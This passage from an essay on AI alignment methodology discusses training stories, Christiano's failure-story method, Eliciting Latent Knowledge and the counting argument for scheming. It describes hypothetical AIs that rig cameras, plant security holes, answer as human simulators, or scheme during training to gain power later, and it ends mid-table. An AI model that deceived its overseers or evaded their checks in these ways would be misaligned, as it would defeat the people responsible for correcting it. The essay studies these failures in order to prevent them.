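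The rationale consists of constraints and nudges. A constraint is a condition that any model produced by training must satisfy, such as fitting the data. A nudge is a reason to expect the intended model rather than another that satisfies the constraints. In the earlier line-and-curve example, passing through the three points is a constraint, and a preference for straight lines is a nudge. At the programmers' company, the ratings are a constraint that both an honest model and a rater-pleasing one satisfy, so the company still needs a nudge towards honesty.

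A training story is an argument with two premises: every model that meets the goal is well-behaved, and the procedure will produce a model that meets the goal. If the staff are 95% sure of the first premise and 90% sure of the second, they should be at least 85% sure that their model will be well-behaved. It is hard to make both premises likely at once. If the goal is vague, such as "a model that gives helpful answers", training will probably produce a model that meets it, but some dangerous models meet it too. A detailed goal can exclude the dangerous models, but fewer models meet it, so it is harder to show that training will produce one.

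Hubinger also wants developers to work out how far they would miss the goal if the rationale were slightly wrong. He considers a rationale based only on inductive bias especially risky, because developers must get everything right before training starts and cannot check what the network is learning.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues more formally from procedure to model. Its theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of harm from using an AI that only makes predictions and has a guardrail around it. The theorem assumes that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were at the start. For example, if one predictor in a million were dangerous initially, and training made dangerous ones at most ten times as common, the chance of ending up with one would be at most 1 in 100,000.

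The design of the training procedure supports this assumption. Training penalises the predictor for departing from the probabilities that the data support, but never for what happens after people use its predictions, so it does not directly select for predictors that steer events. It could still do so indirectly if some trait makes a predictor both more accurate and more dangerous. The limit on harm is only as reliable as the assumption that this indirect effect is small.

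### Which procedure a run belongs to

Both Kalai's test and a training story treat a training run as an instance of a general procedure, but every run is an instance of many procedures. The run that made the medium model was an instance of reinforcement learning from human feedback, of the company's recipe, of the recipe at ten times the original computing power, and of the recipe with one particular seed. These procedures may all have different failure rates. The run happened only once, so it doesn't have a failure rate of its own.

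Philosophers call this the *generality problem* when it arises for reliabilism. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. She is using vision, which is fairly reliable. She is also judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at, although here the obstruction is glass. Reliabilism implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified until somebody specifies which of these processes counts. Conee and Feldman ask for a general rule that picks the process, because otherwise a philosopher could choose whichever one gives the desired answer in each case. They compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and deciding which type that is after the race.

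One such rule is to describe the process in as much detail as possible. Conee and Feldman reject it with the example of Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms look exactly like that, so the process described in full detail always leads to a true belief, even though the reasoning is nonsense. In AI training, the most detailed description includes the seed and everything else that affects the result, so it allows only one possible model. The procedure's failure rate is then either 0 or 100%, and calling it aligned at a given scale just means that the one model is well-behaved. A very broad description doesn't work either. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" covers both careful and careless recipes, so its overall failure rate is a poor guide to any one of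 them.

Conee and Feldman conclude that the problem looks insoluble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, and Jack Lyons's seems the most useful for training procedures. Lyons identifies a belief-forming process with the mind's algorithms and the values of parameters, such as lighting, that affect how they work. Psychologists have to discover the mind's algorithms, but AI developers write their own training code. They can treat scale as a parameter, and they don't have to decide which scale is right because the standard requires good behaviour at every scale. They can leave the seed out of their description of the procedure because they leave it to chance.

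This reply works if the company writes down its procedure before the run and then follows it. The written procedure has to cover when the company may change the data halfway through, restart a run that is going badly, or reject a snapshot. Otherwise, the company could dismiss any bad model by deciding that its run hadn't properly followed the procedure, and no result would count against the procedure.

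The reliabilist Alvin Goldman offers another reply, that people can often tell that a process is reliable without being able to describe it exactly. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. He can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable, even if he can't say how she grips the ball or picks an angle. A company might want to trust its training pipeline on the same grounds, because its models so far have been good. But the company has never seen its pipeline produce a model as capable as the large one, whereas Henry has watched Geraldine take the kind of shot he is judging. The company is more like Henry trying to predict how she would shoot from the other end of the court, for which he would need to know more about how she throws.

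## What it means to assume the worst

The formula for an aligned training procedure requires good behaviour for every w in W, the set of plausible ways learning might work. Nobody can list the members of W. In his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how he works without such a list. He takes a proposed training procedure and looks for a *failure story*, a concrete, plausible account of how it could lead to egregious misalignment. If he finds one, he repairs or discards the procedure, even if he doubts the story will come true.

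### Proposing and refuting

Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails. A plausible story in which the algorithm is uncompetitive also counts against it. If he can't find a failure story, he makes the algorithm more precise, which makes flaws easier to find. If he still can't find one once the algorithm is fully precise, developers should build and test it. When every algorithm he can think of fails, he adds detail to the failure stories to check whether any of them contradicts itself or what he knows about the world.

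Assuming the worst sets a much higher bar than asking for an algorithm that will probably work, but Christiano thinks it could make the research easier in some ways. A single story about how an algorithm could fail is enough to reject it, while finding out how it behaves in practice can take a lot of work. Researchers can also use simple, extreme cases, since the algorithm has to work there too.

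Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story. He expected at best some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a failure story, which would fall well short of a proof, and he thought that experiments could still reveal unanticipated problems. He also admitted that the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. Another was that modern machine learning relies mostly on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well, so alignment might too. These intuitions are weak support for a numerical estimate, and Christiano listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

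He would also count learning why no strategy works as a success. If he keeps finding failure stories, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment could be impossible in the worst case. That account might identify a fact about neural networks that every workable procedure has to rely on, which researchers could then test.

### Planning against human ratings

Christiano's first example is an AI that sees through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train a network, V, to predict the camera footage that would follow from a plan of action. People rate the predicted videos, and another network, R, learns to predict the ratings. In use, the AI searches for the plan a that maximizes R(V(a)), which is the plan whose predicted video people would like best.

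The failure story assumes that V reflects a better understanding of the world than the raters have. Some plans would then gain influence in ways that V accounts for but people can't see or understand. The AI could use this influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction, which can look better than any real future. If the best honest plan would get 8 out of 10 and a staged one would get 10, a thorough enough search will find a plan that covertly gathers resources and stages the fiction.

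Christiano adds details to check that the story still makes sense. Perhaps the developers want the AI to design a computing cluster. The AI sets up configuration files with security holes that people can't understand, and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks the developers use to measure the cluster's performance. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He rejects the algorithm anyway, because nothing in the story contradicts what he knows about the world.

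Every part of the system works correctly in this story. V predicts the footage correctly and R predicts the ratings correctly, so making either network more accurate would not help. A better search would make things worse, as a more capable learner did with the reward button.

### A model of the world at the level of atoms

Developers could give the raters AI assistants, but Christiano has a failure story for that too, in which the assistants can't get at everything the predictor has learned. He hoped to avoid this problem with *imitative generalisation*. Instead of training a predictor that nobody can understand, the developers search for a description of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. The description should seem plausible to people and let them predict the data, such as the next pixel of a video. In symbols, the developers look for the description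 z with the highest value of

log P(z) + log P(data | z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the description, and P(data | z) is the probability that they give to the data when they use it. If people understand the description, they should be able to use it to work out whether somebody has hacked the camera.

In the failure story, the search finds a description of the world in terms of atoms, including a way to read the video file directly off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. This is enough to predict every pixel. A longer description that also explains which arrangements of atoms are people, cameras or hackers predicts the pixels no better, and it is less plausible because it contains more claims. If the explanation takes 1,000 extra bits and each bit halves the plausibility, the longer description is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less plausible. The search therefore returns the shorter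 one, which people can use to predict the video but not to find out about the hackers.

Christiano noticed that this story is inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. In his repaired version, the AI would have to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or just alien. The extra explanation would again reduce plausibility without improving the predictions. He concluded that this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

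One commenter doubted that the story leads to egregious misalignment, because people would notice that they couldn't predict the high-level facts they care about and could send the AI back to look for another description. That seems right, since nobody has to act on a description that can't answer their questions. But the developers still need a description that answers those questions truthfully, and they can't use the footage to check whether it does. If they can't find such a description and give up on the predictor, the procedure is uncompetitive, and Christiano rejects it for that reason instead.

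### What "plausible" rules out

Christiano treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. One way to show this is to find a contradiction in the story, as with the self-simulating computer. He also dismisses stories in which the model is too weak, such as one that can't speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want. Sometimes he adds an assumption about the world and rules out every story that violates it. One such assumption is "strategy stealing", roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence.

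A story can pass all these checks and still be very unlikely or very odd. Many people object that no real network would learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. Christiano agrees, but expects powerful models to take steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubts a technique that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning, since he knows of no alignment scheme that works *because* the model is complicated.

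Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments on *My research methodology* what stops a critic from telling the same failure story about every training procedure. Developers never consider every circumstance. Suppose they overlook one, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else but fails there. Then that circumstance arises, and the model does something terrible. If this story counted against a procedure, every procedure would fail.

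Christiano replied that he starts with roughly that story, but then asks what about H and C makes the model kill people. He usually begins by describing a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Then he tries to refute the story by showing that another model does even better in training, or is easier to learn. Sometimes this works and he drops the story. He can't specify a billion parameters, so at some point he has to judge that the story is plausible enough.

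Shah accepted this but didn't think he could make the same judgements himself. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* says Christiano's essay gives a high-level picture of the research loop but is short on details. Two researchers could therefore apply the standard to the same procedure and reach opposite verdicts, which is a serious weakness in a standard that developers might use to decide whether to train a model. The problem is worse for a favourable verdict. Others can examine the failure story behind a rejection, but when a researcher finds no story, they have to trust that the search was good enough.

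Another commenter tried to place Christiano's standard on a ladder of five, according to when researchers would be satisfied with a scheme:

1. Naive alignment: they can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
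4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write down an argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter pointed out that "worst-case alignment" turns into ordinary paranoia if almost anything counts as plausible, and into typical-case alignment if very little does. Christiano answered that he didn't see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different, and that nobody needs a firm line between them. Over time, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible, until it clearly isn't plausible at all. He saw the security mindset as a more distant stopping point, and expected experiments to replace much of the theoretical work before researchers got there.

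This answer is reasonable for a researcher whose proposals all have failures that are easy to take seriously. It is less helpful for a company deciding whether to train a large model when the only known failure story is a strange one that nobody can quite rule out. That decision depends on how plausible a failure story must be before it counts.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who assume the worst often don't explain why, and different reasons support different conclusions. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes several of these reasons.

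Sometimes an adversary is looking for the worst outcome. Suppose an unaligned AI proposes actions, and ten smart people check them for hidden problems. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions are catastrophic, that doesn't help much, because the AI will look for one that is both catastrophic and hard to spot. Here the pessimist actually expects things to go wrong. Anyone who disagrees has to show that there is no adversary, that the bad actions don't exist, or that they are too hard for the AI to find.

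In other cases nobody is looking for a bad outcome, but most of the available outcomes are bad. Hubinger and colleagues have argued that training has more ways to arrive at a deceptive model than at a robustly aligned one. If so, training will probably produce a deceptive model by accident. This reason also supports a prediction, but the prediction is only as accurate as the estimated share of bad outcomes. If half of the models that training might find are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is 50%.

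A researcher may also assume the worst to find a general solution. For instance, researchers working on one kind of adversarial training assume they have no tools for understanding the inside of a network. They expect to have some, but they want a method that works without them. A solution to the hard version of the problem also solves the easier versions. The researcher doesn't have to believe the hard version is realistic, and can drop an assumption if it makes the problem impossible.

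Finally, a researcher may want to work where effort makes the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success is a logistic function of progress in alignment research relative to the difficulty of the problem. If p is the chance of success, a small amount of progress then raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when p is 50%. This is a reason to prepare for worlds that are worse than expected only if success seems likely. A researcher who thinks failure is likely should instead prepare for worlds that are better than expected.

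Shlegeris also mentions cases where many unlikely events could each cause a disaster, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. If there are a hundred such events, each with an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen. This justifies guarding against all of them, even though each one sounds far-fetched.

Christiano uses this method mainly because he wants a general solution. His story about the cameras gives him a reason to look for a better algorithm than planning against human ratings. He isn't predicting that companies that rely on human ratings will lose control of their AI, so a critic who calls the story unlikely hasn't refuted it.

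### The model and the training algorithm

Shlegeris wrote his essay after noticing he had been confusing two of these reasons. A misaligned model may work against its developers, but the algorithm that trains it does not. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, only adjusts the parameters to improve the score on the training data and does not favor models that will later act against people.

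Suppose the company's large model is misaligned and can get a harmful program past the staff in 100 different ways. The staff block 99 of them. A capable adversary will use the one that still works, so the staff have gained almost nothing. If the model instead picked one of the 100 ways at random, the risk would fall by 99%.

Now suppose the company hasn't trained the model yet. Training might produce any of 200 models, all equally likely, and 100 of them are misaligned. The company changes its data in a way that rules out 99 of the misaligned ones. The risk falls from 50% to 1 in 101, or about 1%, because the remaining misaligned model is no more likely than any of the others. As Shlegeris notes, a model that the company never trains can't interfere with anything. Before training, the risk depends on how common misaligned models are among the possible results.

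This is consistent with the tolerance δ in the definition of an aligned training procedure, which allows a bad model on a small fraction of random seeds. It also explains why Christiano wants a failure story to give a reason training would produce the bad model, not just show that a bad model fitting the data exists.

A training algorithm that selects neither for nor against misalignment could still produce misaligned models often. Under some plausible account of how networks learn, the one misaligned model left in the example could be much easier to learn than the other hundred, so nearly every run would produce it. The formula requires the training procedure to work under that account too. This requirement is there because researchers don't know enough about how networks learn, and they could relax it if they found out more.

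The indifference also gives less protection if developers use inspection results as a training signal, because training then favours bad models that can pass.

### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers routinely assume the worst. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. Shlegeris points out that this is usually false, but a method that works against such an eavesdropper also works against one who reads fewer messages.

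Christiano sees a precedent for his method in the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret. These stories gradually led to exact definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper work out anything about its contents. He hopes the definition of a "plausible failure story" will become more exact in a similar way.

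Christiano acknowledges a big difference between assuming the worst in alignment and doing so in most theoretical computer science, where the worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. A theorist can list every point and line in the graph, but nobody can completely describe a real-world situation. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the whole graph either.

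The comparison had made Wei Dai, a cryptographer, much more pessimistic about AI, and he asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Security proofs often miss real attacks, even after experts have spent decades improving their definitions and methods. Dai himself had published an attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers.

Christiano replied that the attacks were usually easy to foresee. He expected that a person with a theoretical background could take almost any practical system with a security proof and quickly describe attacks the proof doesn't cover. He thought the people who built the system hadn't made security a priority. He suggested SSH as a test, and guessed that somebody already knew of an important weakness in the model behind its security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. But he had only skimmed the proof, and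 said concrete cases of subtle and surprising errors might make him more pessimistic.

The blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* partly supports each of them. It explains that cryptographers often prove security in ideal models that don't match reality, and that these proofs can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure. Cryptographers know that the models are ideal, as Christiano would expect. But they can know that an assumption is false without knowing which schemes will fail because of it, and people use the schemes in the meantime. An alignment researcher could likewise know that a simplified picture of training is wrong without seeing what harm the error does.

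Christiano also questioned the comparison with cryptography, because a cryptographer has to defend against an adversary who already exists, while alignment seems to be more about not creating one. This distinction, which is close to Shlegeris's, helps only while the developers are choosing a training procedure. If they produce a capable misaligned model, they are in the cryptographer's position, with an opponent that may know more than they do.

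Even with good arguments that an algorithm is safe, Christiano would want a lot of testing before anybody used it where a failure would be catastrophic. One test he suggests is to make the training conditions as bad as possible while keeping everything the safety argument depends on. If the model then misbehaves, the argument contains a mistake.

### Whether egregious misalignment is a strange failure

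*My research methodology* originally described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid whatever the facts turn out to be. Yudkowsky called this description bizarre, since he and Christiano both regarded the failure as the default result of optimising for almost anything. He worried that newcomers would think they could safely train a giant model on human ratings as long as nobody added unusual extra code. In his view, the situation is worse than ordinary bad security because nobody can yet show in detail how code that avoids the failure would work.

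Christiano reworded the sentence, though he still thought it was fine. He compared egregious misalignment to a computer that unzips a malicious file and starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger. This may well happen if programmers take no precautions, but it is still a strange thing for an unzipping program to do, and good code should prevent it regardless of the mathematics of compression. He also denied that if optimising for almost anything leads to some result, people's actual attempts to build useful AI must lead to it too.

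Another commenter made the similar point that most possible bridges would fall down, but the ones engineers build rarely do. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can do the equivalent for AI.

Christiano's method doesn't assume that failures are rare, so Yudkowsky could be right about the default without the method being a mistake. The disagreement matters more for the 25–50% estimate, which rests partly on Christiano's feeling that a failure this extreme must be preventable. Programmers can have that feeling about unzipping files because they know how to write a safe program for it, but Christiano has no such example for AI. He argued only that egregious misalignment differs so clearly from what developers want that they can hope to avoid it even in the worst case, and he agreed that this doesn't make it easy.

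## Whether a procedure may rely on how neural networks happen to learn

Any argument that training will produce a good model or a bad one has to explain why. The training data can't settle this, because many models fit them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, work out how many for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power 100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trained on 992 problems, which leaves 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 functions that get all the training problems right. Almost all of these functions do badly on the other problems, but the network learned to add.

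The learning method's inductive bias must have favoured addition. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that a strong enough bias can even produce a model that fits the data slightly worse, just as scientists sometimes prefer a simple theory to a more exact one. A learning method without an inductive bias would be no more likely to return addition than any other function that fits the data, so every useful training procedure relies on one. The dispute is about which biases a developer may count on when claiming that a procedure is aligned at every scale.

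### The translator and the human simulator

ARC's main example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's earlier story about planning against human ratings, the AI might find a plan that makes the footage look good while somebody steals the diamond.

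The predictor must in some sense have information about the theft, since it correctly predicts what a rigged camera will show. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't follow.

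Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's calculations that represent the diamond and puts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and checks whether that position is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

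If the training labels are all correct, both reporters get every question right, so the training data give no reason to prefer the translator. If people mislabel 1% of the questions, a perfect simulator copies their mistakes and scores 100%, while a perfectly honest translator scores 99%. Testing the reporter on new questions doesn't help, because people have to supply those answers too.

Christiano and colleagues first look for better data. They could ask a trusted person to run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, and an observer checks only three others. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right but would still miss an attack that depends on physics no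 human understands.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the reporter would then simulate better-educated people. Its answers would match the translator's only once people had learned everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues think gradient descent may find some knowledge much more efficiently than any process people can follow, so teaching people all of it would make the procedure uncompetitive. They conclude that better data aren't enough and that developers must also design training to favor the translator.

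### How the balance can shift with scale

One way to do this is to add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the quantity that training lowers:

error on the questions + λ × cost of the reporter,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters make the same errors, training should end up with the cheaper one. The developers then know at least part of the inductive bias, because they chose it.

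A penalty on complexity may stop favoring the translator over the human simulator as the predictor grows. The translator seems simpler because it only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But a larger predictor may require a more complex translator, while the simulator can stay the same because people do. If a small predictor models the world as solid objects and a bigger one models it as atoms or fields, it takes more work to get from the bigger one's concepts to "diamond".

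Suppose the simulator always has a complexity of 100 units. The translator has a complexity of 10 units for the small model at the company that sells programming assistants, and this grows as the 0.6th power of the model's size. It is then about 40 units for the medium model, which is ten times as big, and 158 for the large model, which is a hundred times as big. Training produces honest reporters for the small and medium models, so the staff would have been right that simplicity favoured honesty in every model they had tested. But training produces a human simulator for the large model, because the translator becomes more complex than the simulator at about 46 times the small model's size.

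A penalty on computing time looks more promising. Simulating what a person would believe takes computation for each question, while an honest translator can reuse the predictor's calculations. But with a predictor of 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to look at a great many of them, while simulating a person would stay about as hard as before. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of sufficiently hard questions would make honesty the fastest strategy at every size, and they left this for further research.

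"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that use the end of the predictor's calculation. This is meant to penalise human simulators, which need the predicted footage that comes last. However, suppose a thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. People will believe the diamond is safe whether or not it is stolen, so a reporter can save time by answering "yes" before working out whether the theft happens.

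The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can use that state as a random number to choose among the stories that fit the footage, so its answers vary without being any more honest. Where simulating people takes much less computation than translating the predictor's state, this trick also takes less.

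These counterexamples assume a predictor that reasons with a tidy network of variables and probabilities. Christiano and colleagues defend this assumption much as Christiano defended his story about atoms. The examples show that nobody has proved the penalties work at every scale, but not that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

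### Strict and permissive views

ARC takes the strict view that a safety argument may not rest on an unproven bias in how neural networks learn. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work for models of any size, whatever the models learn. They worry that a method could work for human-level AI and fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to invent another. Under this view, developers may not rely on the fact that their reporters have been honest so far. They may still use a bias they build in themselves, such as a penalty on computing time, if they can argue convincingly that it favours honesty at every scale.

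On the permissive view, developers may rely on the biases they observe in networks, just as engineers use the measured strength of steel without deriving it from atomic physics. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find some way to make capable models generalise as intended. One reason for hope is that the model already has the knowledge, so it may naturally learn to report it. Christiano worries that a model may already have to predict people to do its main job and can reuse that machinery to game the training, while honest reporting would need new machinery.

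In the earlier formula, W is the set of plausible accounts of how learning works. Permissive and strict developers both remove every account that conflicts with experiments on existing models, but a strict developer keeps accounts that agree with those experiments and differ at larger scales. The example with the 0.6th power is one of these.

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used…*, an essay on reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods, relies on a more specific bias. It argues that fine-tuning strengthens whatever inside the model produced the rewarded output. If developers prompt a model to play a kind character and reward its answers, they should strengthen kindness. But if a clever model gives the same answers to serve a hidden goal, they strengthen its scheming. The essay therefore advises developers to start while the model is too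 weak to scheme this way. A commenter objects that many substitutes for kindness, such as writing text that users rate as kind, would earn the same rewards. Even if the essay is right about fine-tuning, the same training has opposite effects on weak and strong models, so results from weak models can't support its use on strong ones.

### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith examines a more pessimistic claim about what training favours. He calls a model a *schemer* if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers goes as follows:

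1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has a reason to do well in training now and pursue that goal later.
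3. There are therefore more possible schemers that do well in training than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 depends on scheming being a good strategy, which Carlsmith partly doubts. For example, training may keep changing the model's goals even while the model pretends to be aligned. He also has doubts about the step from 3 to 4, which would follow if training chose at random among the models that do well. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining options, 100 steps could cancel that advantage, and a large training run has far more. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that matters much less if Bob prefers Mexican food.

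He is persuaded instead by a vaguer version, which he calls unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid them all, so he takes the possibility seriously. Overall, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. He expects the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning to outweigh the advantage of its simple goal.

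### Belrose and Pope's reply

Belrose and Pope accept for the sake of argument that there are more schemers, but attack the step from 3 to 4 with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs, so there are more memorisers. By the same reasoning as the step from 3 to 4, we should expect training to produce a memoriser, but the addition experiment shows that this conclusion is false.

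Some neural networks memorise their training data without learning to generalise. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for errors on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had parameters similar to those of networks that generalise well. In one example, ordinary training reached a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data and avoided nearby networks that scored below 53%, although it included no explicit instruction to avoid them.

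The step from 3 to 4 relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one describes the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is:

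- 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random;
- 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre, up to the radius;
- 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Anyone who counts possible models must similarly choose whether to count functions, parameter settings or goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay defends the counting argument by counting parameter settings. Simpler functions leave more parameters free, so more settings produce them. If a network has 100 bits of parameters, a function that fixes 40 of them has 2⁶⁰ settings, and one that fixes 50 has 2⁵⁰, or 1,024 times fewer. A random setting is therefore more likely to give the simpler function, which is consistent with networks generalising well. The parody doesn't refute this version of the argument, but its supporters still have to show that schemers are simple, which they can't do by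 listing possible goals.

Another problem with Premise 2 is that it treats a goal as a part that one could swap without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope expect training to produce a collection of habits instead, because specialised machinery is more efficient than a general planner that can take any goal. Even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it very far. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would be more likely to tell staff to clean the operating theatre forever than to blackmail the management. This is plausible for a simple program that filters plans, but less so for an agent trained for months to pursue long projects.

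Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low number, so they also need evidence that training disfavours schemers. They suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity. They also say that deep networks work like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. The second point is much weaker now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

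The fact that deep networks generalise shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict what training produces, but it can't show that training avoids schemers. A schemer would also do well on new test questions, as a human simulator would, since the schemer's strategy includes doing well on tests.

Another commenter gives better evidence for the permissive view, from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a few percent of training games fixed this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those games. A little data that distinguishes two goals may therefore be enough to teach the intended one. The vault case is harder because people can't tell which answers distinguish the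 translator from the simulator.

### Whether gradient descent favours simple functions

Large neural networks can generalise even when they have more parameters than data points, although researchers before deep learning commonly expected such models to memorise their data. A natural explanation is that training favours simple functions. This bias seems to persist in one respect as networks grow. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, when developers adjust the training settings to suit the network's width. These results concern accuracy on new data, so they don't show whether honest models stay simpler than dishonest ones.

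"Simple" can also mean different things. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the shortest program that does what the network does from the number of parameters the network uses to do it. A function can be simple in one sense and not the other, so anyone who argues that training favours simple goals has to specify the sense and show that training favours goals that are simple in that sense.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses a theory of Bayesian inference which predicts that a simpler, less accurate model sometimes beats a more accurate one. Roughly, the theory gives each candidate the score

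nL + λ log n,

and prefers the lowest. Here n is the number of training examples, L the average error and λ a measure of the model's complexity (not the λ in the reporter's penalty). Suppose an accurate model has L = 0.10 and λ = 20, and a cruder one has L = 0.11 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples, the accurate model scores 238 and the crude one 179, so the crude one wins. With 10,000 examples the scores are 1,184 and 1,192, and the accurate one wins narrowly.

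In this example, more data help because the crude model makes more errors on them. If both models fitted the data equally well, as the two reporters do, L would be the same for both, and the simpler model would be favoured however much data there was. *You Are What You Eat* warns that many training datasets may in this way lead networks to learn simplistic and dangerous substitutes for human values, and that developers who want to align models through training data need to understand how data shape what a network learns. Gradient descent isn't exact Bayesian inference, so the theory is only a guide to real training.

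### Training on stories about AI

Developers can also change a model's biases before post-training, because the base model's habits come from pretraining and affect which behaviour post-training is likely to reinforce. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects those habits. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

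They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios that came from articles, but not those from textbooks. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
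|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
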